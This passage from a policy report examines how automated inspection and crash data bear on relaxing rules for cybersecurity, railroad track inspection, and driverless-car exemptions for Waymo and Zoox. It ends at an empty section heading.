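Attestation is the easiest of these duties to replace, at least in part. An agency would probably learn more about a product's flaws by having AI examine it than by relying on the producer's promise. But secure development also includes precautions that a scan of the finished code may not reveal, such as limits on who can alter it. Good design still matters too. Mozilla's engineers saw AI models repeatedly try and fail to escape Firefox's protections by a route that the company had closed in an earlier redesign. An agency could test what attestation adds by comparing the number of serious flaws that scans find in similar products from companies that do and do not attest.

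AI is less able to replace a patching deadline. It can find a flaw and draft a repair, but the deadline makes an organization install the repair, even when that is inconvenient. If AI could one day test and install patches safely within hours, organizations would meet a three-day deadline with no extra effort. The deadline also produces records of how long each patch takes, which an agency can use to see whether AI has shortened the delay and whether faster patching has led to more outages.

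Incident reporting measures the harm that the other duties are meant to prevent. The number of flaws repaired cannot show whether attacks have become less frequent or less damaging. Congress has passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the government has delayed putting it into effect. BISI, a British research institute, warns in *Trump's Cyber Strategy* that this delay and the loss of staff at CISA could weaken basic defenses.

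Because of the delay, supporters of lighter rules also lack evidence they would need. A useful report would record when the attacker got in, whether a patch already existed and whether the victim had installed it. If most victims were attacked through flaws that nobody had found, the case for relying on AI to find them would be strong. If most had left an available patch uninstalled for months, AI that finds more flaws would have done little for them.

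## Automated track inspection and fewer visual inspections on US railroads

US railroads come close to arguing that AI has lowered the risk on their track, an argument that officials who loosened cybersecurity rules did not make. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has accepted part of the railroads' argument. In December 2025 it allowed them to inspect busy main lines by eye once a week instead of twice if they run automated measuring equipment over the track at least once a month and keep the rate of defects it finds below a limit.

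### What the machines measure

The equipment consists of lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar, with software that turns their readings into measurements. According to *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), a fact sheet from the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the equipment measures track geometry, the position of the rails in three dimensions, including the distance between them (the gauge) and their alignment, relative height and curvature. A laser can detect rails that have spread by a fraction of an inch, which a person can easily miss. The equipment also measures the rails under the weight of a train, which causes weak track to shift.

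An inspector on foot or in a slow vehicle checks much more than geometry. In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators counted 17 other kinds of track problem, including broken ties (the crossbeams under the rails), missing spikes and obstructions. AAR accepts that people are better at judging vegetation and special track work such as turnouts, where trains switch from one track to another. BMWED, the track workers' union, says machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects. Its members' jobs depend on inspections, and the percentage would be more useful if it weighted defects by how likely they are to derail a train.

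Little of this is AI. A laser measures a distance, and a program compares it with the limit in the regulations. Railroads do use machine learning for related work. In *BNSF, FRA Automated Track Inspection Dispute in Federal Court*, Vantuono quotes an FRA researcher describing a system that searches photographs for hairline cracks in joint bars, the plates that connect two lengths of rail. Railroads also use algorithms to predict where defects will develop. But the waiver requires only geometry measurement, and FRA's decision letter does not mention AI.

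### From the first tests to a national waiver

The inspection requirements date from 1971. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, began testing automated inspection in 2014. In 2018 FRA began approving test programs that combined it with fewer visual inspections. The D.C. Circuit (2019) rejected BMWED's challenge to BNSF's program.

In January 2021, FRA gave BNSF a five-year waiver for two territories. According to FRA's *Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2021), automated cars had to measure the track at least every four weeks. The weekly results of a risk model determined how often people had to inspect each segment, from three times a week to twice a month. But in 2022, FRA refused to extend the waiver to more of BNSF's network and turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern. It told BNSF it wanted to wait for an advisory group that was trying to agree on national rules.

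The group met 11 times. According to the decision letter (FRA, 2025), FRA told the group in October 2023 that the tests had demonstrated potential safety benefits from automated measurement, but that a fuller assessment would need more data. Several railroads had never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests, so they had not tested the effect of doing so. The group closed in March 2024 without a consensus.

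BNSF had meanwhile sued. Judge Jerry Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, found that FRA had "barely articulated any basis at all" for its refusal. When FRA refused again with a longer explanation, Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, ordered it to expand the waiver. One judge dissented, arguing that the court should have left the decision to the agency responsible for safety.

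Railroads can run automated inspections as often as they like without a waiver, and they need permission only to cut visual ones. In the 2024 opinion, Smith therefore agreed with FRA that the right comparison was between automated inspections with a full schedule of visual inspections and automated inspections with a reduced one. In the four-way comparison, both of these cases include the technology. But the law allows a waiver that is "consistent with railroad safety", so he held that BNSF did not have to show that the cuts would make the railroad safer.

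AAR asked for a national waiver in April 2025. Requests had stalled under the Biden administration's head of FRA, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025). Supporters of AAR's petition cited President Trump's executive orders on deregulation as well as the test results. The change of administration probably mattered a lot, since FRA had already analyzed most of the test data by 2023.

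### What the railroads asked for and what they got

FRA sorts track into classes by speed, and the faster classes have tighter geometry limits. In the waiver, a geometry defect is a condition that would force the railroad to lower the track by at least one class. A severe defect, which FRA calls a "multiclass drop", would force the railroad to lower the track by two or more classes.

| | Normal rule | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
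|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry tests | Optional on most lines | One a month | One a month |
| Response to a defect | Immediate | Within 72 hours of the test | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Response to a severe defect | Immediate | Within 48 hours of the test | Immediately on notification |
| Most defects allowed per 100 miles tested | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |
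| Most severe defects allowed per 100 miles tested | No limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Normal inspections resume | – | After two months over a limit | The following week |

The two deadlines cover different actions and start at different times. AAR's would have given railroads 72 hours from the test to check a defect on site or start dealing with it, and the repair might have taken longer. FRA gives railroads 24 hours to "protect" the defect, for example by slowing trains down, starting when a qualified employee has reviewed the data. FRA requires that review to be prompt but sets no time limit for it, so trains could still run at full speed over a defect for more than 24 hours after the machine recorded it.

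In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, AAR's lawyer Stephen Gordon (2025) defended AAR's limit of 4.0 defects per 100 miles as well below the industry's earlier average of 5.91, but high enough for the waiver to cover much of the network. But the lines in the test programs had averaged 3.08 before the tests began, so they would have met that limit without any improvement. Their rate fell to 0.24 during the programs. FRA's stricter limit of 2.0 still allows about eight times as many defects as those lines had during the programs.

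If inspections are evenly spaced and never miss anything, trains run over a new defect for an average of half the time between inspections. That is 1.75 days with two visual inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and about 7.6 days with the two a month that AAR wanted. With monthly machine tests, which find smaller geometry defects than a person can, it is about 15 days.

Gordon argued that the conditions that the machines cannot detect develop slowly. This is reasonable for a rotting tie, but not for a fallen tree or a washout. Norfolk Southern partly answers this objection by noting that crews still make special inspections after major storms and floods.

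### The figures of 4.54 and 0.01

Supporters often cite BNSF figures showing that automated inspection found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and manual inspection found 0.01. In the 2023 court opinion, Smith attributed these figures to BNSF's own observation. *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill, says they come from two years of testing and that the 4.54 includes defects people found in the reduced visual inspections as well as those the machines found. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2023) gave the manual figure as 0.1, ten times too high, and described both figures as "problems" without mentioning track geometry.

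The 0.01 figure almost certainly counts only geometry defects, because BNSF was arguing that its technology was better at finding those, and inspectors find far more defects of other kinds. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX's inspectors found 252 defects, none involving geometry, in 56,989 miles of visual inspections in April 2026, or 0.44 per 100 miles. BNSF therefore compared inspectors with machines only on the task the machines were built for.

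Counting defects per mile also favors whichever method covers the track less often. If a machine tests a line once a month, an inspector covers it eight times, and each finds one defect, the machine's rate is eight times as high. This can explain only a small part of a ratio of 454 to 1, though, and even the twelve senators accept that machines are better at finding geometry defects.

How much better is unclear. FRA found a ratio of 200 to 1 in BNSF's first test program. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the waiver, says some pilot programs found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspections did. The railroads' filings from before they started using the waiver, as BMWED reports them, show smaller differences:

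| | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

At BNSF and Union Pacific, the machines found two to five times as many geometry defects as people did. The ratio may be so much lower than 200 because years of automated testing have already led the railroads to fix most of the defects that people miss, which would be a success for the technology. But BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while its machines found 10. Some of the defects the inspectors found may have developed between machine tests.

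At each railroad, the inspectors found at least four times as many defects in total as the machines did. Most of the defects the inspectors found were of kinds the machines do not look for, so BMWED's emphasis on the totals is as one-sided as BNSF's comparison. The table is better evidence that the two methods find different defects, and therefore that a geometry test cannot simply replace an inspection.

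When CSX's inspectors checked the defects that the machines had reported, they did not find 33 percent of them. Some of those reports were probably errors, but others may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train.

### Objections and replies

Opponents cite the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train at Joplin, Montana, which killed three passengers. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) quote the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusion that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The senators added that AAR had not explained how derailments would fall if railroads checked up to 75 percent less often for defects the machines cannot detect. FRA limited the cut to 50 percent, but the objection still applies to the smaller cut.

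AAR's main reply is that the machines detect the effects of defects they can't see. If the ties rot or the ballast (the crushed rock under the track) shifts, the rails move and the track's geometry changes. Mike Rush, AAR's head of safety, told the Associated Press that the machines measure "the ultimate performance" of the track. This argument works well for gradual damage that affects the position of the rails. It is weaker for a cracked rail, which may stay in place until it breaks, and it does not apply to an obstruction.

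The railroads also argue that inspectors with fewer routine trips can spend longer on switches and other parts that a person must check. Norfolk Southern says that in its own 18-month test, this extra time led to improvements in areas the automated system cannot check. If that is right, fewer inspections could find more defects. But the waiver does not require railroads to spend the saved time on such inspections, and they could cut jobs instead. Jared Cassity of the union SMART-TD said in a statement the day after FRA's decision that cutting jobs was the real aim, since nothing had prevented railroads from using the machines more. BMWED warns that inspectors who visit a line less often know it less well and may miss subtle changes.

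Fewer visual inspections could also mean fewer injuries to inspectors, who would make fewer trips along the track. AAR cites federal data showing that slips and falls are the leading cause of injury among railroad employees. A comparison that counted only derailments would leave out this benefit.

### The reversion trigger

If either defect rate goes above its limit, the railroad has to resume two visual inspections a week. This is a reversion trigger, and the calculation is simple:

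defects per 100 miles = defects found ÷ miles tested × 100

For 1,500 miles of testing, the results would be:

| | Defects found | Per 100 miles | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All geometry defects | 27 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Pass |
| All geometry defects | 33 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Fail |
| Severe defects | 1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Severe defects | 2 | 0.13 | 0.1 | Fail |

The railroad must pass on both counts. It must calculate the rates by the Saturday after a test, and if it fails, the extra inspections start in the week beginning that Sunday. FRA rejected AAR's plan to allow two months over the limit because the plan did not adequately counter the risk of derailment. The required response is much faster than that of bank regulators, who counted a trading model's exceptions every quarter.

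With so few severe defects, chance strongly affects whether track passes. If severe defects occur at random and average λ per 1,500 miles, the probability of finding no more than one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). Track with half the permitted rate (λ = 0.75) would fail 17 percent of the time, and track with twice the permitted rate (λ = 3) would pass 20 percent of the time. With 15,000 miles of testing, each of these errors would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

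Averaging defects over longer distances hides local problems, however. FRA lets railroads propose how to group their lines for the calculation. If a group has ten lines of 150 miles each, and nine have one defect each while the tenth has 15, the group averages 1.6 defects per 100 miles and passes, although the tenth line has five times the permitted rate. But a large group is also a risk for the railroad, because every line in it loses the waiver if the group fails.

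The railroads have grouped their track very differently. Union Pacific divided 2,198 miles into ten groups, BNSF divided almost 24,000 miles into two, and CSX put all 4,516 of its miles into one. In April, before its waiver began, CSX's machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing. CSX could find 534 over the same distance, almost nine times as many, and still pass.

FRA also warned railroads not to manipulate the data. Because the standards depend on speed, a railroad could order trains to slow down on a stretch of track just before a test so that some defects no longer counted, then lift the order afterward without repairing anything. FRA encourages railroads to slow trains where they know the track is poor, but they must fix the problem before lifting the order and be able to produce records of the work. The warning is sensible, because German banks gave lower risk estimates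 once those estimates reduced their capital requirements.

The trigger's biggest weakness is that it counts only geometry defects. FRA treats these as a sign of whether the railroad is maintaining its track properly, which is reasonable up to a point. But with fewer visual inspections, people may miss broken ties, loose joints and worn switches, and the trigger does not count those. Cardwell (2025), in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, told union members that the cuts were subject to "immediate reversal the moment safety declines". That is true only of declines that appear as geometry defects. For any other decline, FRA would have to step in, which it can do by pausing a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition.

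### Results so far

Union Pacific started using the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF started on the southern half of its territory on April 5. CSX followed on July 1, on lines that include most of its corridor along Interstate 95, and BNSF was due to add its northern half on July 5. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2. BMWED estimated that nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track would be under the waiver from July.

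Railroads must send FRA monthly reports, which it has promised to publish with its own analysis. The available accounts of the results come mainly from the opposing sides. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) contains these findings from the first month's reports:

- Union Pacific exceeded the limit for severe defects on three of its ten routes.
- BNSF failed to test more than 1,000 miles of track, and Union Pacific more than 100.
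- Union Pacific had three derailments on lines under the waiver in just over a month.
- BNSF's report contained no data on derailments, although the conditions require a list.

Each of the three Union Pacific routes that failed may have had only one severe defect. The average group has about 220 miles of track, and a single severe defect puts any group over the limit unless the railroad has tested at least 1,000 miles. The conditions still required Union Pacific to restore the second weekly inspection on those routes.

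Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (September 2026) reports no track-caused derailments on the company's waiver routes. The union's count could still be right, because trains also derail for other reasons, such as faulty wheels. The company says its machines have found more than 200 geometry defects since March, five times as many as visual inspections found. It also objects to judging track by the number of defects, because railroads could use routine maintenance to fix 96 percent of the defects its inspectors found. That is a fair answer to BMWED, but the same objection applies to the company's claim that its machines found five times as many defects.

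It is also unclear how much the railroads have cut visual inspections. BMWED says it received confirmation in the spring that Union Pacific and BNSF had gone down to one a week. Union Pacific says it inspects more often than the waiver requires. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that four trains have derailed just west of Altoona this year, two of them since the waiver took effect there. But Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. If that is true, the waiver did not cause those derailments, and the region's record is not evidence for cutting inspections either.

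FRA anticipated this problem and warned that data from a railroad that does not reduce visual inspections "cannot be used to show" that reductions are safe. Each railroad must therefore report how far it has cut these inspections, for example from two a week to an average of 1.2.

FRA was similarly careful about the benefits AAR had promised, which were earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. It wrote that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions", and invited railroads to propose ways to measure each benefit. The measure has to match the benefit, so fewer injuries among train crews would not show that inspectors were safer. But this part of the program is voluntary, and CSX declined to take part. FRA could have required the data, since the railroads had used these benefits to justify their request.

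### Whether the trial can answer the question

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the waiver as a field test to collect data. The test is better designed than the earlier test programs because FRA set the limits beforehand, railroads cannot change which lines are included during the first year, and they must report any derailment on those lines within 24 hours.

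But FRA did not require a control group of similar lines that have the same automated tests and still have two visual inspections a week. Instead, each railroad must compare its track's condition each year with its condition just before the waiver. If a railroad starts testing more often and visually inspecting less at the same time, this comparison can't separate the two effects. The extra tests could improve the track even if cutting visual inspections did harm, and the comparison wouldn't show how much better the track would have been with the extra tests and both weekly inspections.

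According to BMWED (2026), BNSF was still operating under an extension of its older waiver in February. On the lines that waiver covered, people may already have been inspecting track as little as twice a month, so the year before the new waiver cannot show what full inspections would have achieved.

Derailments are also too rare to show quickly whether cutting inspections makes them more frequent. In a hypothetical example, the lines under the waiver would have an average of 40 track-caused derailments a year with full inspections and 48 with the cuts. An average of 40 can easily produce anything from 28 to 52 in a single year by chance, so 48 would not stand out. Over five years, the total would be 240 instead of 200, which is outside the normal range of roughly 172 to 228. But FRA would need a control group to know that it should expect 200 and that 240 is therefore too many.

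FRA can partly estimate how cutting inspections affects safety by comparing lines where railroads have cut them by different amounts. However, the railroads decide where to cut, and a sensible railroad would start with its best track. Those lines would then look safer even if the cuts had made them slightly more dangerous.

FRA could set up a fair comparison without much difficulty. It could pair lines with similar traffic, weather and age, run monthly automated tests on both, and randomly choose which one drops to a single visual inspection. Its own inspectors could then visit both lines unannounced and count the broken ties and loose joints. These defects are more relevant than track geometry, and they are more common than derailments, so differences would show up sooner. FRA would also have to decide beforehand how much worse a result it would accept, as in a non-inferiority test.

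FRA plans to review the results after the first year and consider whether to allow even fewer inspections. That review is a good opportunity to make a control group a condition of any further cut. If FRA instead relied on low geometry defect rates, it would be extending the waiver on evidence about the part of the job that machines already do well.

The waiver expires on December 5, 2030, unless FRA extends it, and FRA can change or withdraw it sooner on safety grounds. Congress could also end it. The Secure Tracks Act, which BMWED supports, would write two visual inspections a week into law, and *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* proposed a similar requirement for main lines in the faster track classes. BMWED argues that machines should not replace inspectors until someone has clearly shown that this is equally safe. But if the law required two visual inspections a week on every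 main line, no railroad could test whether machines can safely replace some of them.

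## Crash records of driverless cars and exemptions from vehicle rules

Railroads have too few derailments to show quickly whether cutting inspections is safe. Driverless cars can offer better evidence because injury crashes are more common. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Waymo's cars have steering wheels and brake pedals, and the company did not need an exemption from federal vehicle standards to run them. Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have neither, received an exemption in July 2026.

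### What a crash record can justify

Four kinds of rules are in dispute, and a good crash record is relevant to some of them more than others:

| Rule | What it does | What a good crash record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Design standards | Require brake pedals, mirrors, windshield wipers and other equipment for a human driver | How well the software drives, but little about a car with different equipment |
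| Cap on exemptions | Limits a manufacturer to 2,500 exempted cars a year | Whether a larger fleet of the same cars would be safe |
| Crash reporting | Makes companies tell the government about crashes | Nothing, because the record depends on the reports |
| State powers | Let states license taxi services and restrict where the cars go | Whether a state should admit the cars, but not whether Congress should take over the decision |

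The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal standards, has already relaxed crash reporting. In 2025 it stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crashes that had seldom led it to follow up, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It still received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems in the second half of that year. Follow-up on reports, including those about driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Before it required reports, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news.

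Even small cuts to reporting can damage the evidence. In June 2025, NHTSA removed the question about a crash's zip code from its reporting form, then restored it that September. Crash rates vary so much between neighborhoods that a fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers requires knowing where each crash happened.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its crash data with the human figures it uses for comparison. Multiplying its rates by its mileage gives the totals in the first three rows:

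| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo builds the human baseline in several steps:

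1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of roads its cars use, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's own rate is per vehicle, so the human rate has to be as well.
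3. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

The allowance for unreported crashes is the easiest of these steps to criticize, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. But removing it would lower the rate for human drivers from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

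The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury rate varies little across its five main areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco, even though Waymo's cars have a slightly lower injury rate in Phoenix. A company that expanded into places where people already drive safely should expect a reduction of less than 82 percent.

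Waymo's methods come from papers in peer-reviewed journals, many of them by its own researchers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections in the largest study, which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo is not a neutral party, even with peer review, but it lets anyone download the data and repeat the calculation.

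Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims over 3.8 million miles. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, describes its review of 736 crashes of automated cars. Its researchers judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles.

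### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's human baseline includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi probably replaces a sober taxi driver in a fairly new car more often than it replaces a drunk driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that no public source gives the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. In the larger Swiss Re study, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims even when compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. No such comparison exists for sober drivers, so the size of Waymo's advantage over them is unknown.

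Some critics point out that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has no one inside who could be hurt. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

The mix of roads and driving conditions is a more serious limitation. Waymo matches its cars and human drivers by location but not by time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The comparison is therefore unfair to Waymo if its cars do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, and too favorable if they do less. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to judge, so the 82 percent figure is not evidence for allowing its cars on them.

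Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. This is consistent with the data on human drivers, since police do not count an untouched car as part of a crash. But if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while swerving around it, the crash would not count against Waymo.

The figures also combine crash data from different software versions used over several years. A new version could be less safe than the average of the old ones, and crash data might not show this until the cars had driven many millions of miles. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to avoid deploying such a version.

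### Why the evidence on deaths is weaker

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is a small sample. If a fleet averages *r* deaths per mile and the deaths are independent, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has had no deaths in *n* miles, the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

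The RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

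Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its three crashes with serious injury or death set a maximum of three among the crashes it has classified. The upper bound depends heavily on how many of the three were fatal:

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
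| 3 | 2.9 |

The US death rate has recently been about 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles. If Waymo had no fatal crashes, it could just about claim to have matched that rate. If it had even one, the data could not rule out that its cars are more deadly than human drivers. The data would not suggest that they are, either, since human drivers at the national rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If all three crashes were fatal, Waymo would have to reach about 700 million miles in total without another fatal crash to show that its rate is below 1.1.

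The national rate is only a rough benchmark. It includes rural highways, where Waymo does not operate, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published a more suitable benchmark and says it will use that one once its vehicles have driven enough miles.

The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise estimate of the reduction in injuries. Chance could easily move the count of 182 to anywhere between about 156 and 210, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 percent instead of at 82. The count of three serious crashes is much less certain, but its upper bound of 7.8 is still 87 percent below the 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. If five of the omitted crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86 percent.

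A car that avoids so many serious crashes probably avoids many deaths too. Waymo also has some direct evidence from a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but Waymo designed both the software and the test. A regulator could reasonably rely on the claim about injuries now and treat the claim about deaths as likely but unproven.

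### The exemption for Zoox

Zoox asked NHTSA in August 2025 to exempt its robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox's legal argument was that full compliance would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as compliant cars. This is a version of the equivalent level of safety test. Zoox supported its argument with nine appendices and answers to the agency's questions, but the public could see only redacted versions.

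NHTSA accepted the argument. The exemption lasts from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers up to 2,500 cars a year (NHTSA, 2026). It allows Zoox to charge for rides, which an earlier exemption for demonstrations did not. Zoox still has to satisfy state regulators in Nevada and California, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The finding of equal safety is mainly about equipment, and it doesn't establish that Zoox's software drives as well as a person. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that no federal performance requirements exist for driving software. The agency added that in an exemption decision it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". It could ask whether a car without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as a car with one, but it could not refuse the exemption on the grounds that the software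 might brake too late.

Cathy Chase, who leads a highway safety group, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet that they're safe". That is too sweeping for driverless cars in general, given Waymo's record, but it is harder to dismiss for Zoox. IIHS counted ten Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not tell whether that was a high number for the distance driven, because only Waymo's mileage was available.

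Waymo's record shows that software can drive more safely than people on city streets, but not that another company's software does. A drug regulator, for comparison, would not approve one company's pill because a competitor's pill worked. Zoox uses different software from Waymo in a different vehicle, and Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions that the company had recently recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke.

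If each company had to prove its own cars safe, the proof need not take decades, because injury crashes are much more common than deaths. Human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles on streets like those in Waymo's comparison. A company with five or fewer over that distance could claim with 95 percent confidence to be safer than human drivers, and a company as good as Waymo would have a 98 percent chance of passing this test. Zoox's demonstration fleet had 105 cars, which would cover 3 million miles in about a year if each drove 80 miles a day.

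Supporters see the exemption as a way to get this kind of evidence. Dalton argued in *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition* that it would produce real-world safety data in a controlled way and help regulators write better standards. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups supported Zoox's request, while labor unions were among the critics. Blind people could benefit from cars that need no driver, but crash comparisons would not measure that benefit.

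NHTSA also kept much of its control. Under its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, Zoox must follow "Operational Authorizations", which set out how it may use the cars. The agency can widen these as the technology improves, and it says it can change such terms when safety problems arise. This is more flexible than the single set of permanent conditions it used to attach to exemptions. But NHTSA's general description of the system includes no reversion trigger, such as an injury rate that would automatically reduce the size of a fleet. The railroads' waiver for track inspection has one based on track defects, even though these measure harm less directly than injuries do.

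### Tesla, Congress and the cap

US carmakers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, and Tesla has not sought an exemption for its Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car. A former industry executive told Axios that the Zoox decision would help Tesla certify the car itself, because NHTSA had confirmed that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. The agency was stricter about the equipment, and by September it was investigating Cybercabs that Tesla had deployed in Austin, according to Bode (2026). He quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who took the investigation as a sign that the agency was very frustrated with Tesla. Zoox had also certified its own cars at first, but NHTSA investigated and made the company remove its statements of compliance as a condition of the demonstration exemption in 2025.

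The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would set safety standards for every manufacturer's driverless cars, override state laws on them and allow cars without manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Representative Gus Bilirakis, who argued that the technology could save lives because human error causes most crashes. This is a reason to want safe driverless cars, but it does not show how safe any particular one is. Software also makes errors, and the share of crashes that people cause now cannot be used to predict how often it will make them.

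The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe enough. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that manufacturers would not routinely have to submit it to the government. Regulators can't check a safety case for mistakes if they never receive it.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to CongressDocket. The full committee then voted 48 to 1 for a different vehicle bill that had no major provisions on driverless cars. As of June, the committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, but its leaders hoped to include it in a larger transportation package (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

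The proposal to raise the cap on exempted cars from 2,500 to 90,000 a year is often linked to the same bill, but AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* attributes it to a separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, which would also let exemptions last five years.

The cap matters because it limits the harm from a bad car as well as the benefit from a good one. Suppose each car drives 40,000 miles a year on streets like those in Waymo's comparison. The table shows how one year's production would change the annual number of injury crashes:

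| | 2,500 cars | 90,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as Waymo's | 310 fewer | About 11,000 fewer |
| 20 percent more injury crashes than human drivers | 75 more | About 2,700 more |

A cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles is sensible for a company that has shown very little, but it is a heavy restriction on one that has already shown it can match Waymo on safety. A flat cap of 90,000 would give both kinds of company the same freedom. Congress could instead let the limit rise with each company's own record, starting at 2,500 and increasing after a few million miles with a low injury rate.

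### Failures that crash rates miss

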